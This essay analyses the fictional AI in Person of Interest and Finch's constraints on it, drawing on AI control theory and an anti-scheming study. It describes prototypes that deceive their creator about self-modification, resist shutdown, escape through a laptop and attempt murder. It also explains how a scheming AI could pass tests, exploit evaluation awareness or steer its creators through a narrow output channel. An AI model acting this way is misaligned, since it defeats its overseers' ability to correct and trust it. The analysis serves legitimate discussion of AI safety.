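# Harold Finch's constraints on the Machine in Person of Interest

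## The series, the Machine and the terms used

*Person of Interest* is an American television drama that Jonathan Nolan created for CBS. It ran for 103 episodes over five seasons, from 22 September 2011 to 21 June 2016. The early episodes follow a crime procedural format, in which a small team in New York learns each week that someone is about to be the victim or perpetrator of a violent crime and tries to prevent it. The team gets its information from the Machine, an artificial intelligence that reads surveillance data and predicts planned acts of violence. Over time the series becomes a story about the Machine, the limits its builder put on it, and its war with Samaritan, a rival AI without those limits. In *15 Years Ago Today*, an anniversary piece for SlashFilm, Motamayor (2026) credited the later seasons with prescient thoughts on AI.

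The last season has only 13 episodes, while the earlier ones have 22 or 23, so the end of the Machine's story goes by quickly. The main problem was money rather than ratings. CBS did not own the series and earned too little from it, as Fisher (2026) explained in the TVLine article *Person Of Interest*.

Harold Finch (Michael Emerson), a reclusive billionaire programmer who lives under several bird-themed aliases, built the Machine. Nathan Ingram (Brett Cullen), his friend since university and his partner in the software company IFT, dealt with the government while Finch stayed out of sight. John Reese (Jim Caviezel) is a former soldier and CIA officer whom Finch hires to do the physical work of saving people. Root (Amy Acker), whose real name is Samantha Groves, is a hacker who reveres the Machine as a god and becomes its human go-between. Sameen Shaw (Sarah Shahi) killed suspected terrorists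 for the government using the Machine's information, without knowing where it came from, until her employers betrayed her. John Greer (John Nolan), a former MI6 officer, runs the private intelligence firm Decima Technologies and brings Samaritan into operation.

### Where the idea came from

Nolan has given two compatible accounts of where the idea came from. In World Screen's *Exclusive Interview* he recalled growing up in Britain in the 1970s, when the authorities were putting up security cameras in response to IRA bombings. As a child he worked out that there were more cameras than people to watch them. He told Semafor in *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) that the more immediate source was *The Dark Knight*, the 2008 Batman film he co-wrote. In that film Batman hunts the Joker with a surveillance system that runs on the city's mobile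 phones, and a colleague objects that "this is too much power". Nolan understood that only neural networks could process so much data, but the film had no room for the point. While another of his scripts, *Interstellar*, was in development, he pitched the idea to the producer J.J. Abrams. For television he split Batman into two men, a rich technologist and a damaged vigilante, and had them deal with the ordinary crimes that superheroes rarely address.

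The AI was part of the plan from the start. Nolan recalled in Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest‘s Creators Had To Fight For The Show* that someone asked early in development whether the show needed to explain where its information came from. His fellow showrunner Greg Plageman insisted that it did.

In May 2025, Nolan told Semafor that people were talking to him about *Person of Interest* more than about almost anything else he had made. The AI boom probably explains the renewed interest, since the show's characters fight over gaming consoles for their graphics processors and its hostile AI steals generators for electricity. Nolan did not claim to have a gift for prediction. He credited his writers and his conversations with people in the field, including Elon Musk and the DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. A creator's impression of his own show's standing is weak evidence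 of a revival. However, Fortress of Solitude's *The Dark Knight Co-Writer Made a Batman Show Without Batman* reports that the series reached Netflix in Britain, Canada, Australia and Latin America in March 2026, which gave viewers there a new chance to find it.

### Northern Lights and its numbers

In the World Screen interview, Plageman named Total Information Awareness as a real model for the Machine. It was a US government project to find terrorists by searching very large stores of data. In the story, it is one of several failed predecessors. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agencies have the legal power to read emails and monitor calls, but no way to get through the material. A secret programme code-named Northern Lights is meant to solve this. Its officials want a system that can identify terrorists before they act.

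The Machine provides less information than a search engine would. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, a long article by fans of the series, it slips a person's Social Security number, the nine-digit identifier that the US government issues to individuals, into FBI or NSA reports with no sign of where it came from. Programme staff know the source only as "Research". In the series, this identifier is called a *number*. A *relevant number* is linked to a national security threat and goes to the government. An *irrelevant number* is linked to ordinary premeditated violence, such as a domestic murder, and the Machine originally deleted the list of these each midnight. Finch and Reese work from the irrelevant numbers, which they can receive because Ingram secretly added a back door called the *Contingency*.

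The officials soon want more than numbers. In "RAM", an episode set mostly in 2010, the head of the programme, known as Control, complains that with access to the system her people could find a fugitive immediately. Jimmy Ryan, reviewing the episode in SpoilerTV's *Person of Interest* (2014), took this to mean that the Machine had stopped supplying the government after Ingram's death. Several readers replied under the review that the relevant numbers had kept coming, and that Control wanted to see everything the Machine saw. The readers' interpretation is more convincing, because Finch built the Machine to give out numbers and withhold everything else, which is what "access" would add.

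### The Machine's history

The Machine counts its days from 1 January 2002, so fans can date much of its history precisely. Most of the dates below come from the Person of Interest Wiki's history of the Machine and the same wiki's chronology, *Pre 2011*.

| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| October to December 2001 | Finch builds and destroys a series of prototypes |
| 1 January 2002 | Finch starts the 43rd version, which becomes the Machine |
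| 8 February 2005 | Ingram gives the government its first relevant number |
| 24 February 2005 | The Machine officially goes online |
| 11 August 2006 | Finch installs the *nightly wipe*, which erases the Machine's own memories at midnight |
| 12 July 2009 | IFT ships the Machine to the government; Ingram has just added the Contingency. The price is one dollar (date of sale disputed) |
| 13 September 2010 | Finch discovers the Contingency and suspends it |
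| 26 September 2010 | A government bomb kills Ingram and injures Finch, who then turns the Contingency back on |
| September 2011 | Finch recruits Reese |
| 1 May 2013 | A virus from Decima forces a hard reset. Root and Reese get 24 hours of *God Mode*, full access to the Machine's knowledge. The Machine comes out free of Finch's control |
| 16 April 2014 | Samaritan goes online |
| 5–6 May 2015 | Samaritan nearly destroys the Machine; Finch's team saves a compressed core in a briefcase and later rebuilds it |
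| November 2015 (day uncertain) | Finch releases a computer virus, ICE-9, that destroys Samaritan and the original Machine. A copy of the Machine survives |

The sources give different dates for the one-dollar sale. The article on the Machine mentions the sale and the shipping in one sentence and dates both to July 2009. *Pre 2011* puts the sale on 25 February 2005, the day after the Machine went online, and adds that the government shut down the competing Samaritan project that same day. The earlier date is more likely because it explains why Samaritan lost its funding when it did. If so, the government bought the Machine in 2005 and took delivery four years later.

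There is a smaller discrepancy over when Ingram installed the Contingency. The history page gives 11 July 2009, while *Pre 2011* gives 1:16 the next morning. The dates for the end of the war are less clear. The article on the Machine dates the original's death to 17 November 2015, whereas the history page dates an attempt on the US president's life to 4 November and gives no dates for later events. The three days on which Finch shut down misbehaving prototypes (13 October, 29 November and 31 December 2001) seem undisputed, and Person of Interest Wiki's *Flashbacks (Season 4)* also lists them.

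### The constraints

Finch fears that people will misuse the Machine, whether they are officials, hackers, or well-meaning insiders such as Ingram and himself. He has a separate fear of what the Machine itself might become or do if it were free to grow.

| Constraint | What it forbids | Danger it is meant to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | Telling anyone what the Machine has seen, what crime it expects, or whether the person is victim or perpetrator | Misuse by people |
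| Relevant and irrelevant lists | Passing on violence that does not threaten national security | Misuse by people |
| Nightly wipe | Keeping memories from one day to the next, and so developing an identity | The Machine itself |
| Sealing | Remote access of any kind; changes require physical access to the hardware or follow a cyber-attack | Misuse by people |
| No action for itself | Intervening in the world on its own judgement, including to protect Finch | The Machine itself |

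Finch explains some of these constraints, but his motives for others have to be inferred. He says that remote access would let a hacker take control, and he defends the nightly wipe to Ingram by calling a Machine that outgrows its code an "existential risk", as the Person of Interest Wiki reports. His reason for discarding the irrelevant list is less clear. When he finds the Contingency, he tells Ingram that they should not play God, a worry about the two of them as much as about the government. The number-only rule makes most sense in light of Control's complaint, since an official who receives only nine digits cannot use the Machine to look up whomever she likes.

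Finch is normally the Machine's *Admin*, the person it recognises as entitled to instruct and change it. Sealing the system therefore also limits Finch, who would have to repair it.

### Terms from the theory of AI control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard vocabulary for such measures in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability. It appeared after CBS had broadcast the first three seasons of the series. Bostrom divides the ways of keeping an AI safe into *capability control*, which limits what the AI can do, and *motivation selection*, which shapes its goals.

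A summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists four kinds of capability control. Boxing confines the AI to a few narrow channels to the outside world. Incentive methods place it in an environment that rewards good behaviour. Stunting limits its abilities or its access to information, and tripwires are tests that shut it down at signs of danger. The forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four kinds of motivation selection. Developers can write the goals or rules out directly, or give the AI modest ambitions that are limited in scope ("domesticity"). They can also give it a procedure for working out the right values ("indirect normativity"), or start from a mind that already has decent motives and enhance it ("augmentation").

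Most of Finch's constraints are capability control. The number-only rule is a box that lets very little information out, and the nightly wipe is a pure form of stunting. The seal is an unusual box, since its main purpose is to keep people out. The ban on independent action is harder to classify. If the Machine can act but refrains because Finch has told it to, the restraint lies in its motives. Finch also works on those motives directly. Person of Interest Wiki's *Harold Finch* recounts a scene set in 2003 in which Finch teaches the Machine chess, then tells it that people are not pieces and that no one is worth more than anyone else.

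Bostrom's distinction is part of a larger problem, which *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, divides into two. The first is a sponsor's problem of getting the people it hires to carry out its wishes, and the second is a developer's problem of getting an AI to carry out the developer's. Observing the AI's behavior will not solve the second problem, because a clever system could behave well until it no longer needed to. Northern Lights has the first problem with Finch, who accepted its commission and delivered a system that could not do everything the buyer wanted. Finch has the second problem with the Machine. His fear of the government fits neither problem, because in that case the sponsor is the danger, and three of his five constraints address it.

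According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom also holds that either kind of method must be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the AI could have a decisive advantage over the people trying to control it. Finch nominally meets this condition, since every constraint is in force before he hands over the Machine in 2009.

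An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions or reports information. An *agent* is an AI that pursues goals by acting in the world. *Corrigibility* is the property of an AI that accepts correction, modification and shutdown by its legitimate overseers without resisting or deceiving them.

When Finch first delivers the Machine, it is a *closed system*, which gives out only numbers. It is close to an oracle, except that nobody can ask it questions. After it is rebuilt in 2015, he makes it an *open system*, which his team can question and which can help them directly. Its conduct had already changed by November 2012, when it invented a human identity and began buying up New York payphone companies without Finch's knowledge, although the original restrictions were supposedly still in force.

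## The failed prototypes and Finch's case for constraint

When the Machine began buying payphone companies behind Finch's back in 2012, he had known for eleven years what an unrestrained version of it might do. The flashbacks in "Prophets" (season 4, episode 5, first broadcast on 21 October 2014) show how he found out. They are set in the last months of 2001, before he started the version that became the Machine, and each takes place on a prototype's first day of operation. In the present-day story, Finch and Root argue about whether they can trust the Machine while they protect a pollster who has noticed that Samaritan rigged an election.

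### Three first days

On 13 October 2001, Finch is trying to teach a prototype morality by giving it a survival problem about two people, Bob and Alice. The prototype concludes that Bob should leave Alice. According to TV Tropes' *Prophets*, a fan-written page on the episode, this answer prompts Finch to examine the program's code more closely, and he finds a line he did not write. He asks who added it, and the prototype replies that "Admin" did, meaning Finch himself. He shuts it down and warns Ingram that they will have to govern the system carefully.

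On 29 November, Ingram cannot log in to a new prototype, although he should have administrator's rights. It tells Finch that only Finch is Admin. Ingram tries again from his own laptop, and Finch realises that the program is breaking into the laptop to get out into the world. One contributor to Nice Girls TV's *Person of Interest Roundtable* describes this as tricking Ingram into giving up his password. The prototype ignores Finch's commands, so he pulls the plug. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest: Prophets* quotes him as saying, "I need to constrain it, control it, or one day it will control us."

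By 31 December, Finch is testing several versions together to see which works best. They try to destroy one another once they learn what he is doing. When Finch refuses to let one of them out, it overheats a server until the server catches fire. The fire is meant to set off the room's halon system, which smothers flames with gas and would suffocate Finch as well. He survives and smashes the computer with a hammer. Afterwards he tells Ingram that he will try again the next day and that he needs to teach the program how to care.

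The attempted murder is the most dramatic of these events, but the lie in October is probably the more useful warning because it was easier to miss than a fire. Finch discovered it only because an odd answer made him check the code, and because he happened to be the person the program blamed.

### Finch's argument

In the present-day story, Finch tells Root that only one of 43 versions did not try to trick or kill him, and that he could control that one only by crippling it. Fan accounts of the line differ slightly. Nice Girls TV has "escape or kill", while Person of Interest Wiki adds that some versions tried to kill the others. The TV Tropes wording, "trick or kill", fits the flashbacks best, because the October prototype did nothing worse than alter itself and lie about it, which would not make it a failure if only escape and murder counted.

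Finch never sets out his whole case in order, but his remarks in the episode amount to the following:

1. A mind that can predict people can also deceive them.
2. Nearly every version he built turned on him.
3. He cannot see inside the one that did not.
4. He must therefore limit that one, even if it seems good.

The link between prediction and deception is convincing as a claim about ability. To foresee a murder, the Machine has to work out what someone wants, what he knows and what he will do next. With the same knowledge of Finch, it could work out what would reassure him. A later episode, "If-Then-Else", gives some idea of how well it knows people. While Finch's team is trapped in a gunfight, the Machine simulates a huge number of possible plans and saves time by replacing the team's dialogue with descriptions. Root's line in one simulation is "Funny yet insightful retort", according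 to Person of Interest Wiki's *If-Then-Else*.

The October prototype was much less skilled at deception, since it lied to the one person who could be certain it was lying. But skill at deception does not give a system a reason to deceive, and Finch relies on his record of failures for evidence of a motive.

### Why the prototypes turned on him

Finch explains the record by saying that human beings are born with friendliness, whereas AIs are born only with objectives. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already made a similar argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), using the example of a robot built to play chess. Without special precautions, he argued, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, simply because it had a goal.

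A goal-seeking system compares actions by how far each one advances its goal. Suppose the robot expects to win a thousand more games of chess if it stays on and none if its owner switches it off. Preventing the switch-off then scores higher than allowing it, unless something else in the robot's goals counts against interfering. The same is true of almost any goal the robot can pursue only while running. The robot also has a reason to protect the goal itself, because it would win fewer games if someone reprogrammed it to play draughts. It has a reason to acquire extra computers and spare copies too, because they would help it win more.

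The prototypes' behavior closely matches what Bostrom calls *instrumental convergence*, in which systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones.

| What the prototype did | Intermediate goal it fits |
|---|---|
| Added code to itself (October) | Self-improvement |
| Said that Finch had added the code (October) | Keeping the change |
| Locked out Ingram and ignored Finch's commands (November) | Avoiding modification and shutdown |
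| Broke into Ingram's laptop (November) | Reaching more computers, where it could also copy itself |
| Attacked the other versions (December) | Surviving a contest that Finch meant only the best version to win |
| Started the fire (December) | Removing the person who could switch it off |

The advice to Bob does not belong in the table. The prototype had nothing to gain from Bob leaving Alice, so its answer is better evidence of how it valued people than of what it needed for itself.

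The resemblance to Omohundro's paper may not be a coincidence. In *Person of Interest DVD*, a post from 5 October 2014, Omohundro announced that he had discussed the future of AI with Nolan and Plageman for the third season's DVD. "Prophets" aired 16 days later. The showrunners had therefore already spoken with the person best known for the idea, though the post does not establish that the writers took the flashbacks from his work.

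In his talk *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro compared the chess robot to a human sociopath obsessed with the game. His abstract for *Paper on The Basic AI Drives* (2007) more carefully defines the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for a designer to counteract them.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the general claim, asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. Gallow found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, and another towards keeping one's present desires. The second bias supports Bostrom. However, a bias only makes a choice more likely, so instrumental convergence explains the form of the failures better than it explains why 42 of 43 attempts failed.

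Finch's way of working may explain the rest. If the October version was among the first, he went through 42 failures in about 80 days, or roughly one every two days. One programmer built them all in a hurry, so they probably shared many of his assumptions and mistakes. He could learn a good deal from them about his own method in 2001, but they are weaker evidence about every AI anyone might build, or about a version he worked on for years.

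The Doux Reviews critic, who writes as sunbunny, complained instead that the murderous prototypes seemed to revise the established story. In earlier episodes Finch had seemed to trust the Machine, at least in its restricted state, and one of his early problems with it was that it was too attached to him. Both accounts can be true, since a version that is attached to Finch can follow 42 that were not. But the complaint shows that whether a version turned on Finch was too narrow a test. A Machine that put his survival first would pass it and might still let strangers die, and Finch wanted it to care about people in general.

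### What passing a test proves

In October 2001, Finch could still inspect a prototype by reading its code. The finished Machine, by contrast, repairs, updates and patches itself, and its start-up screen lists neural networks and "evolutionary generators" among its components. What a neural network has learned is spread over a mass of numerical settings, so a programmer cannot read it line by line. Although Finch built the Machine, his claim to Root that they do not understand it at all is reasonable.

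Finch therefore has to judge the Machine by its conduct, which was good from the start. Person of Interest Wiki lists several early exercises. In February 2002 he had the Machine find him in a game of hide-and-seek, and in June he taught it to track people through New York's surveillance feeds. In September 2003 he tested it at a blackjack table in Atlantic City, and early the next morning it saved him from a hit-and-run.

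Finch faces a problem that Bostrom described for developers. A program that hides its aims could pass such tests as easily as one that cares about people. As an invented example, suppose that out of every 1,000 versions Finch might build, 20 care about people, 20 hide their aims well enough to pass, and 960 misbehave openly. Testing removes the 960 and leaves 40, half of which are hiding their aims, so a version that passes is as likely to be dangerous as good.

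If *c* is the share of versions that care and *h* the share that hide successfully, the chance that a passing version cares is *c* / (*c* + *h*). The openly hostile versions are not in the formula, so whether Finch caught 42 of them or 4,200 should not affect his confidence in the survivor. The length of his search is also weak evidence, because success on the 43rd attempt is about equally likely whether or not some versions hide their aims. With these numbers, he would need 25 attempts on average to get a version that passed, or 50 if no version ever hid its aims.

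Testing is still useful. In the example, a few months of it raises the chance that Finch has a caring Machine from 2% to 50%. Further tests can also help if a hiding version sometimes slips. If each new test had an independent 10% chance of exposing a hiding version, passing twenty more would raise his confidence to about 89%. But if the program recognises every test and never slips, his confidence stays at 50% however many tests he runs. More capable programs should be better at hiding, so *h* may grow as the Machine improves. If *h* were 10% instead of 2%, the chance that a passing version cares would fall to one in six.

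A fifth-season episode makes the problem worse. When the team rebuilds the Machine in 2015, it loses its sense of time and relives everything it has experienced, including Finch's destruction of its 42 predecessors, so it treats him and his friends as threats. The wiki describes this destruction as his 42 attempts to kill *it*, as though the prototypes and the Machine were one continuous mind. It is unclear whether the 43rd version had access to those memories in 2002. If it did, it knew from its first day what Finch was looking for and what happened to versions he caught.

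Researchers have found a real counterpart to this problem called *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's models to reason about rules against covert behavior, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, before acting. In tests, the o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert behavior. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

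A model may behave more carefully when it thinks someone is checking, as people do, so the experiment does not show that o3 had a hidden plan like the December prototype's. But the finding weakens the inference Finch would like to draw, that a machine that behaves well under observation will behave well in general. The hit-and-run is somewhat better evidence than hide-and-seek because Finch had not arranged it, but the Machine still knew who he was and that he would learn what it had done.

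Plageman put it well when he told a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that Finch built an AI that he "supposed was sympathetic to humankind" (quoted in Maass, *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*).

### Teaching the Machine to care

When Finch asks how the Machine really differs from Samaritan, Root answers that the difference is Finch himself. He raised the Machine, so she thinks he should expect it to have turned out differently from an AI that nobody taught to value people. Alexa Planje similarly suggested in The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest: "Prophets"* that Finch's influence had made the Machine the better-natured of the two.

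The difficulty with this reply is that Finch also made the 42 versions that failed, and the first one we see lied to him while he was giving it a lesson in morality. His involvement therefore cannot be enough. Root could answer that upbringing takes time, and that the prototypes had at most a day with Finch while the Machine had years. That is plausible, but it assumes that the 43rd version was already willing to learn, since a version that was hiding its aims would have sat through the same lessons.

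The best evidence for Root's side comes from the chess lessons in "If-Then-Else", which CBS broadcast on 6 January 2015. The Machine has asked Finch to teach it, and he sits alone at a board in Battery Park while it sends its moves to his phone. A fan transcript, *Harold imparts advice to an Artificial Intelligence in its infancy*, gives two of the scenes in full. Finch first explains how quickly the possible games multiply, from 72,084 by the second move to 9 million by the third. The Machine texts him the figure for the fourth, 318 billion. He tells it that nobody can foresee them all, which can make the first move terrifying. But it also means that there are almost endless ways to repair a mistake, so the Machine should relax and play. The Machine then opens with f3, one of the weakest first moves in chess.

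By the last scene, after a single afternoon, it is playing at grandmaster level and asks for another game. Finch refuses. He says he does not enjoy chess because it comes from a brutal age when people thought that kings were worth more than pawns. He teaches it that anyone who looks at the world as a chess game "deserves to lose".

The first lesson is about method, or how the Machine should act when it cannot calculate everything. By watching the Machine play, Finch can check that it has learned this. The second lesson is about value, and a game of chess cannot show whether the Machine has accepted it, because a perfect player would make the same moves whether it agreed with Finch about people or thought him sentimental.

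The gunfight around these flashbacks seems to be a better test. Samaritan has crashed the stock market and trapped the team under the New York Stock Exchange, and the Machine looks for a plan that will stop the crash and get everyone out. It rejects option 336,742, in which Finch dies, and option 506,738, in which Root and Reese die, before settling on option 833,333. The Machine appears to have learned that it must not sacrifice people.

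The wiki's account of why it rejects the other plans is less reassuring. The Machine needs Finch to operate, Root to communicate with the team, and Reese to carry out missions, which are much the same reasons a chess player has for protecting a queen. This is a fan's summary, and it may leave out better motives. Both failed plans also leave the economy in ruins, so the Machine had ample reason to reject them whatever it felt about the team. Its choice is consistent with having understood Finch's teaching, but also with merely finding his friends useful.

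Plageman told io9 in *Forget Skynet* that nobody knows whether an emerging AI will be moral, so the writers created one that is moral and another that may not be. The audience can side with Root because it can tell which role the writers gave the Machine, while Finch can judge the Machine only by what it does.

A commenter under the Doux Reviews piece raised another problem with Root's answer by asking what will happen when Finch dies if he is the only difference between the two AIs. If Root means that his presence keeps the Machine in line, its good behavior will last only as long as he does, but if she means that he formed its values, they could outlast him. Finch clearly hoped they would. During the chess lessons, he warned the Machine that he would be gone one day and that it would have no one to talk to, and he asked it to remember what he had said about people. According to the wiki,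 that afternoon became part of its basic training material.

Finch's conclusion that he should also restrict the Machine does not quite follow from his three premises. It also depends on how much good a caring Machine could do without the restrictions, and on whether the restrictions would work against a hostile one. Let *p* be the chance that the Machine is hiding its aims, *H* the harm it would do in that case if free, *e* the share of that harm that the restrictions prevent, and *G* the good they prevent if the Machine does care. Restricting it is worthwhile when *p* × *e* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*. At even odds, restrictions that stop only a tenth of the harm are still justified if the harm is more than ten times the lost good. Finch fears a catastrophe for humanity, so for him *H* is enormous and even poor restrictions look worthwhile.

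The weak point is *e*. The November prototype ignored Finch's commands until he cut the power, and he needed a hammer to stop the December one. Restrictions that the program has to carry out had already failed him, so he had a strong reason to want a Machine that would not try to break them. He meant to achieve this by teaching it, and the restrictions, including the nightly wipe, were there in case the teaching failed. This is a sensible combination, but both protections can fail together, because a version clever enough to pretend it has learned the lessons is also the one most likely to find a way around the restrictions.

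## Reporting a number and nothing else

Finch could not be sure that his lessons had worked, so he also limited what the Machine could report. Its normal output is a single Social Security number, with no name, time, place or reason, and no indication of whether the person will be the victim or the perpetrator.

According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine works out whether each person is likely to be a victim or a perpetrator, but it sends only the number. For a possible victim, it considers who opposes the person, how easily an attacker could find them and whether they could defend themselves. For a possible perpetrator, it considers motivation, predisposition and capability.

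The output varies a little. The wiki mentions one case in which the Machine sent an immigrant's registration number and another in which it sent a marriage licence number. Sometimes several numbers arrive together. MetaFilter's *Number Crunch* recounts that Finch receives four in the episode of that name and explains that when this happened before, the numbers were usually linked. In "Endgame" he receives 38. The first few belong to police officers, most of them known members of HR, a criminal organisation inside the New York police, according to MetaFilter's *Endgame*. A batch of numbers therefore gives Finch an extra clue, because he can look for what the people have in common.

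### How the numbers arrive

The government finds the Machine's numbers in FBI and NSA reports and cannot trace them. Finch also made sure that officials could not get more information by taking the Machine apart. TV Tropes explains that he gave them no plans or documentation and encrypted the operating system, so all they can do is feed it data and wait.

Finch gets his own numbers by payphone. The Machine calls and recites words that stand for the titles and authors' initials of books in the abandoned library where he works. He finds the books and joins their Dewey Decimal numbers (the subject codes that many libraries put on the spine) to make a Social Security number. MetaFilter's *The Contingency* describes a scene in which Reese, after Root kidnaps Finch, has to work out this system from a list of words and the library's books. If each book supplies the three digits before its decimal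 point, one Social Security number takes three books. The 38 numbers in "Endgame" would have taken 114 books, which fits the piled-up table that Reese finds when he arrives.

This is weak encryption, since anyone who recognised the words as book titles could look them up, but a person who overheard the call would probably take it for nonsense. Finch can receive only nine digits, partly because he is hiding the back door from the government. "If anyone ever found out, I'd lose access," he tells Reese in the first episode (transcript, Person of Interest Wiki, *Episode 1x01 “Pilot”*).

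The government receives only nine digits for a different reason. According to an IMDb plot summary, Finch withholds the details of an attack to prevent officials from abusing the Machine. An official with full access could look up where a journalist slept last night or who attended a protest. The rule also protects privacy, because the Machine has watched millions of people and identifies only a few. Finch gives another reason in the third-season episode "4C", where he says he would rather "a human element remain in determining something so critical as someone's fate", as quoted in Person of Interest Wiki's *4C*.

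These purposes conflict. The Machine should reveal as little as possible to protect privacy and frustrate officials, but the rule also leaves the decision to people while withholding most of the information they would need to make it well.

### Diane Hansen

The first number that Reese investigates belongs to Diane Hansen, an assistant district attorney with the best conviction record in her department. Finch tells him that she might be the victim or the perpetrator, but both men soon treat her as the victim. Reese narrows the possible attackers to her colleague Wheeler, whom she dated the year before, and Lawrence Pope, whom she is prosecuting for five murders.

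During the trial, Detective Lionel Fusco lets slip a detail that suggests Pope is innocent. Hansen visits Pope in jail and promises to find the real killers. They are a group of corrupt police officers, led by a detective called Stills, who rob drug dealers, kill the witnesses and have Fusco frame other people. Hansen then lies to Wheeler about what Pope told her, and Reese sees Wheeler searching the files on Hansen's computer. Reese concludes that Wheeler is working with the killers and that Hansen has good reason to distrust him.

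Every clue also fits the opposite explanation. Hansen runs the group, she visited Pope to find out how much he knew, and Wheeler was searching her files because he had begun to suspect her. Reese follows her to a meeting with Stills, carrying a machine gun to protect her, and learns the truth only when he hears her order Wheeler's murder. Fusco captures him a moment later, but Reese escapes and reaches Wheeler's building in time to save Wheeler and his young son. The next day in court, Hansen tries to play a 911 call, but the recording that plays is of her giving the order.

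The case supports Finch's faith in human judgement, though less neatly than he might like. A number could not have convicted Hansen. Reese's investigation produced evidence that a court could hear, and it led him to change his mind when the facts contradicted his first interpretation. If he had acted on that interpretation, he would have protected Hansen, a murderer, from the person she meant to kill next.

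However, the uncertainty was dangerous. Somebody stabbed Pope to death in his cell while Reese was looking for the threat in the wrong place, and Reese nearly died too. If the Machine had added the word "perpetrator", he would have watched Hansen as a suspect from the start instead of guarding her. Human judgement also didn't keep the response within the law, since Reese shot Stills dead and made Fusco dispose of the body.

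The case also weakens the argument from privacy. To find out what the number means, Reese breaks into Hansen's flat, copies her files, hides a camera and turns her phone into a microphone. The Machine presumably had much of this information already. Withholding it keeps Hansen's private life out of government reports, but two strangers then have to spy on her again.

### How much can nine digits say?

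Information theory can measure how narrow this channel is. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among *n* equally likely options contains log₂ *n* bits. Nine decimal digits allow a billion combinations, so a number can contain at most log₂ 1,000,000,000, or about 29.9 bits. The true maximum is slightly lower because some combinations are never valid Social Security numbers.

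| Choice | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any nine-digit number | 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 |
| One resident of New York | 8,000,000 | 22.9 |
| One of 1,000 people heading for violence | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| One person on Reese's flight in "4C" | 130 | 7.0 |
| Victim or perpetrator | 2 | 1.0 |

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary English contains roughly one bit per letter. Thirty bits is therefore about as much information as five or six words. This limit helps protect against an AI that might try to talk its way out of confinement, because the Machine cannot use one number to flatter an official, make a long argument or smuggle out a copy of its code.

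The number of bits in a message doesn't measure how much depends on the choice. An order to launch a missile or hold fire contains one bit. Suppose the Machine foresees 1,000 violent crimes over the next few weeks and Reese has time to stop one. It needs only ten bits to choose which crime an armed man will try to stop. If it sends one number a week for a year, with 1,000 candidates each time, it chooses among 10¹⁵⁶ possible sequences of missions.

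The Machine could also pursue a private aim while sending only accurate numbers. It could send the number of a witness whose survival suited it, and Reese would find a killer at the witness's door. Week after week, he could confirm that the threats were real without learning why the Machine had chosen those people over others. Finch's rule limits what the Machine can say about a person, but the Machine still chooses whose number to send.

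### The man in seat 4C

"4C", which CBS broadcast on 14 January 2014, is the clearest example of how much a short message can do. By then, a corrupt policeman has murdered Detective Joss Carter, a close ally of the team, and Reese has quit. Mark, who reviews the series on the blog Mark Watches, thinks Reese blames the Machine because it knew so much but gave him no way to save her.

Reese tries to fly to Istanbul, but the flight is overbooked and he ends up on one to Rome. Once he is in the air, a message on another passenger's phone directs him to seat 4C. The man sitting there is Owen Matthews, a programmer whom two US marshals are taking to testify about the Black Market Bazaar, an online drug market that runs on bitcoin. Reese soon finds one of the marshals unconscious and his gun missing. He rings Finch and accuses him of arranging the trip. Finch knows nothing about it, which leaves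 the Machine. (By this time the virus of May 2013 had freed it from Finch's control.)

Reese does not want the job and hopes a warning to the remaining marshal will be enough, but someone drugs the marshal and Reese has to step in. TV Tropes' *4C* counts five assassins from three groups. A killer from a Colombian cartel tries to inject Owen with a drug that would make his death look like a blood clot. Two former Israeli agents, posing as honeymooners, then try to kill him. The fourth assassin works for the ISA, the secret American agency that kills people whose relevant numbers come up. He nearly kills Reese before Owen knocks him out with a golf club.

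Owen claims that he only built the website and could identify its creator, known as the Sphinx. Reese works out that Owen himself is the Sphinx. Owen defends his business as a way of making the drug trade less violent, and according to Gizmodo he boasts of having 100 million in bitcoin.

Finch suspects that Owen is a relevant number and asks Shaw to find out what her old employers want with him. She drugs Hersh, the ISA's senior killer, with a truth serum. He tells her that the agency had been taking 30% of the site's revenue to add to its budget and would be embarrassed if Owen talked.

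Finch does not think this explains the Machine's interest, because he built it to prevent national tragedies, not scandals. He searches the first cartel assassin's email and learns that the cartel has another assassin on board, with orders to crash the plane if necessary. This fifth assassin, a flight attendant named Carlos, shoots the captain, knocks out the co-pilot and sends the plane into a dive. Reese breaks into the cockpit with a drinks trolley and overpowers him, while Finch remotely lands the plane in Rome with a joystick on his desk. Everyone appears to survive, and Reese returns to the team.

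According to Person of Interest Wiki, the ISA received Owen's number but misread it, assuming that his testimony was the danger to the nation when the Machine was warning about a crash. It also seems to Mark that the ISA got the number. The Doux Reviews critic sunbunny initially suspected something similar but concluded that the agency never received a number and was just trying to avoid a scandal.

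The second explanation is simpler, since the ISA had been taking Owen's money and did not need the Machine to know that he was dangerous. But the wiki's *Persons of Interest* lists him among the relevant numbers, which the Machine normally passes to the government. The agency may have received his number and decided that it confirmed what it already wanted to do. This is a common way to misread an ambiguous message, even for intelligent people.

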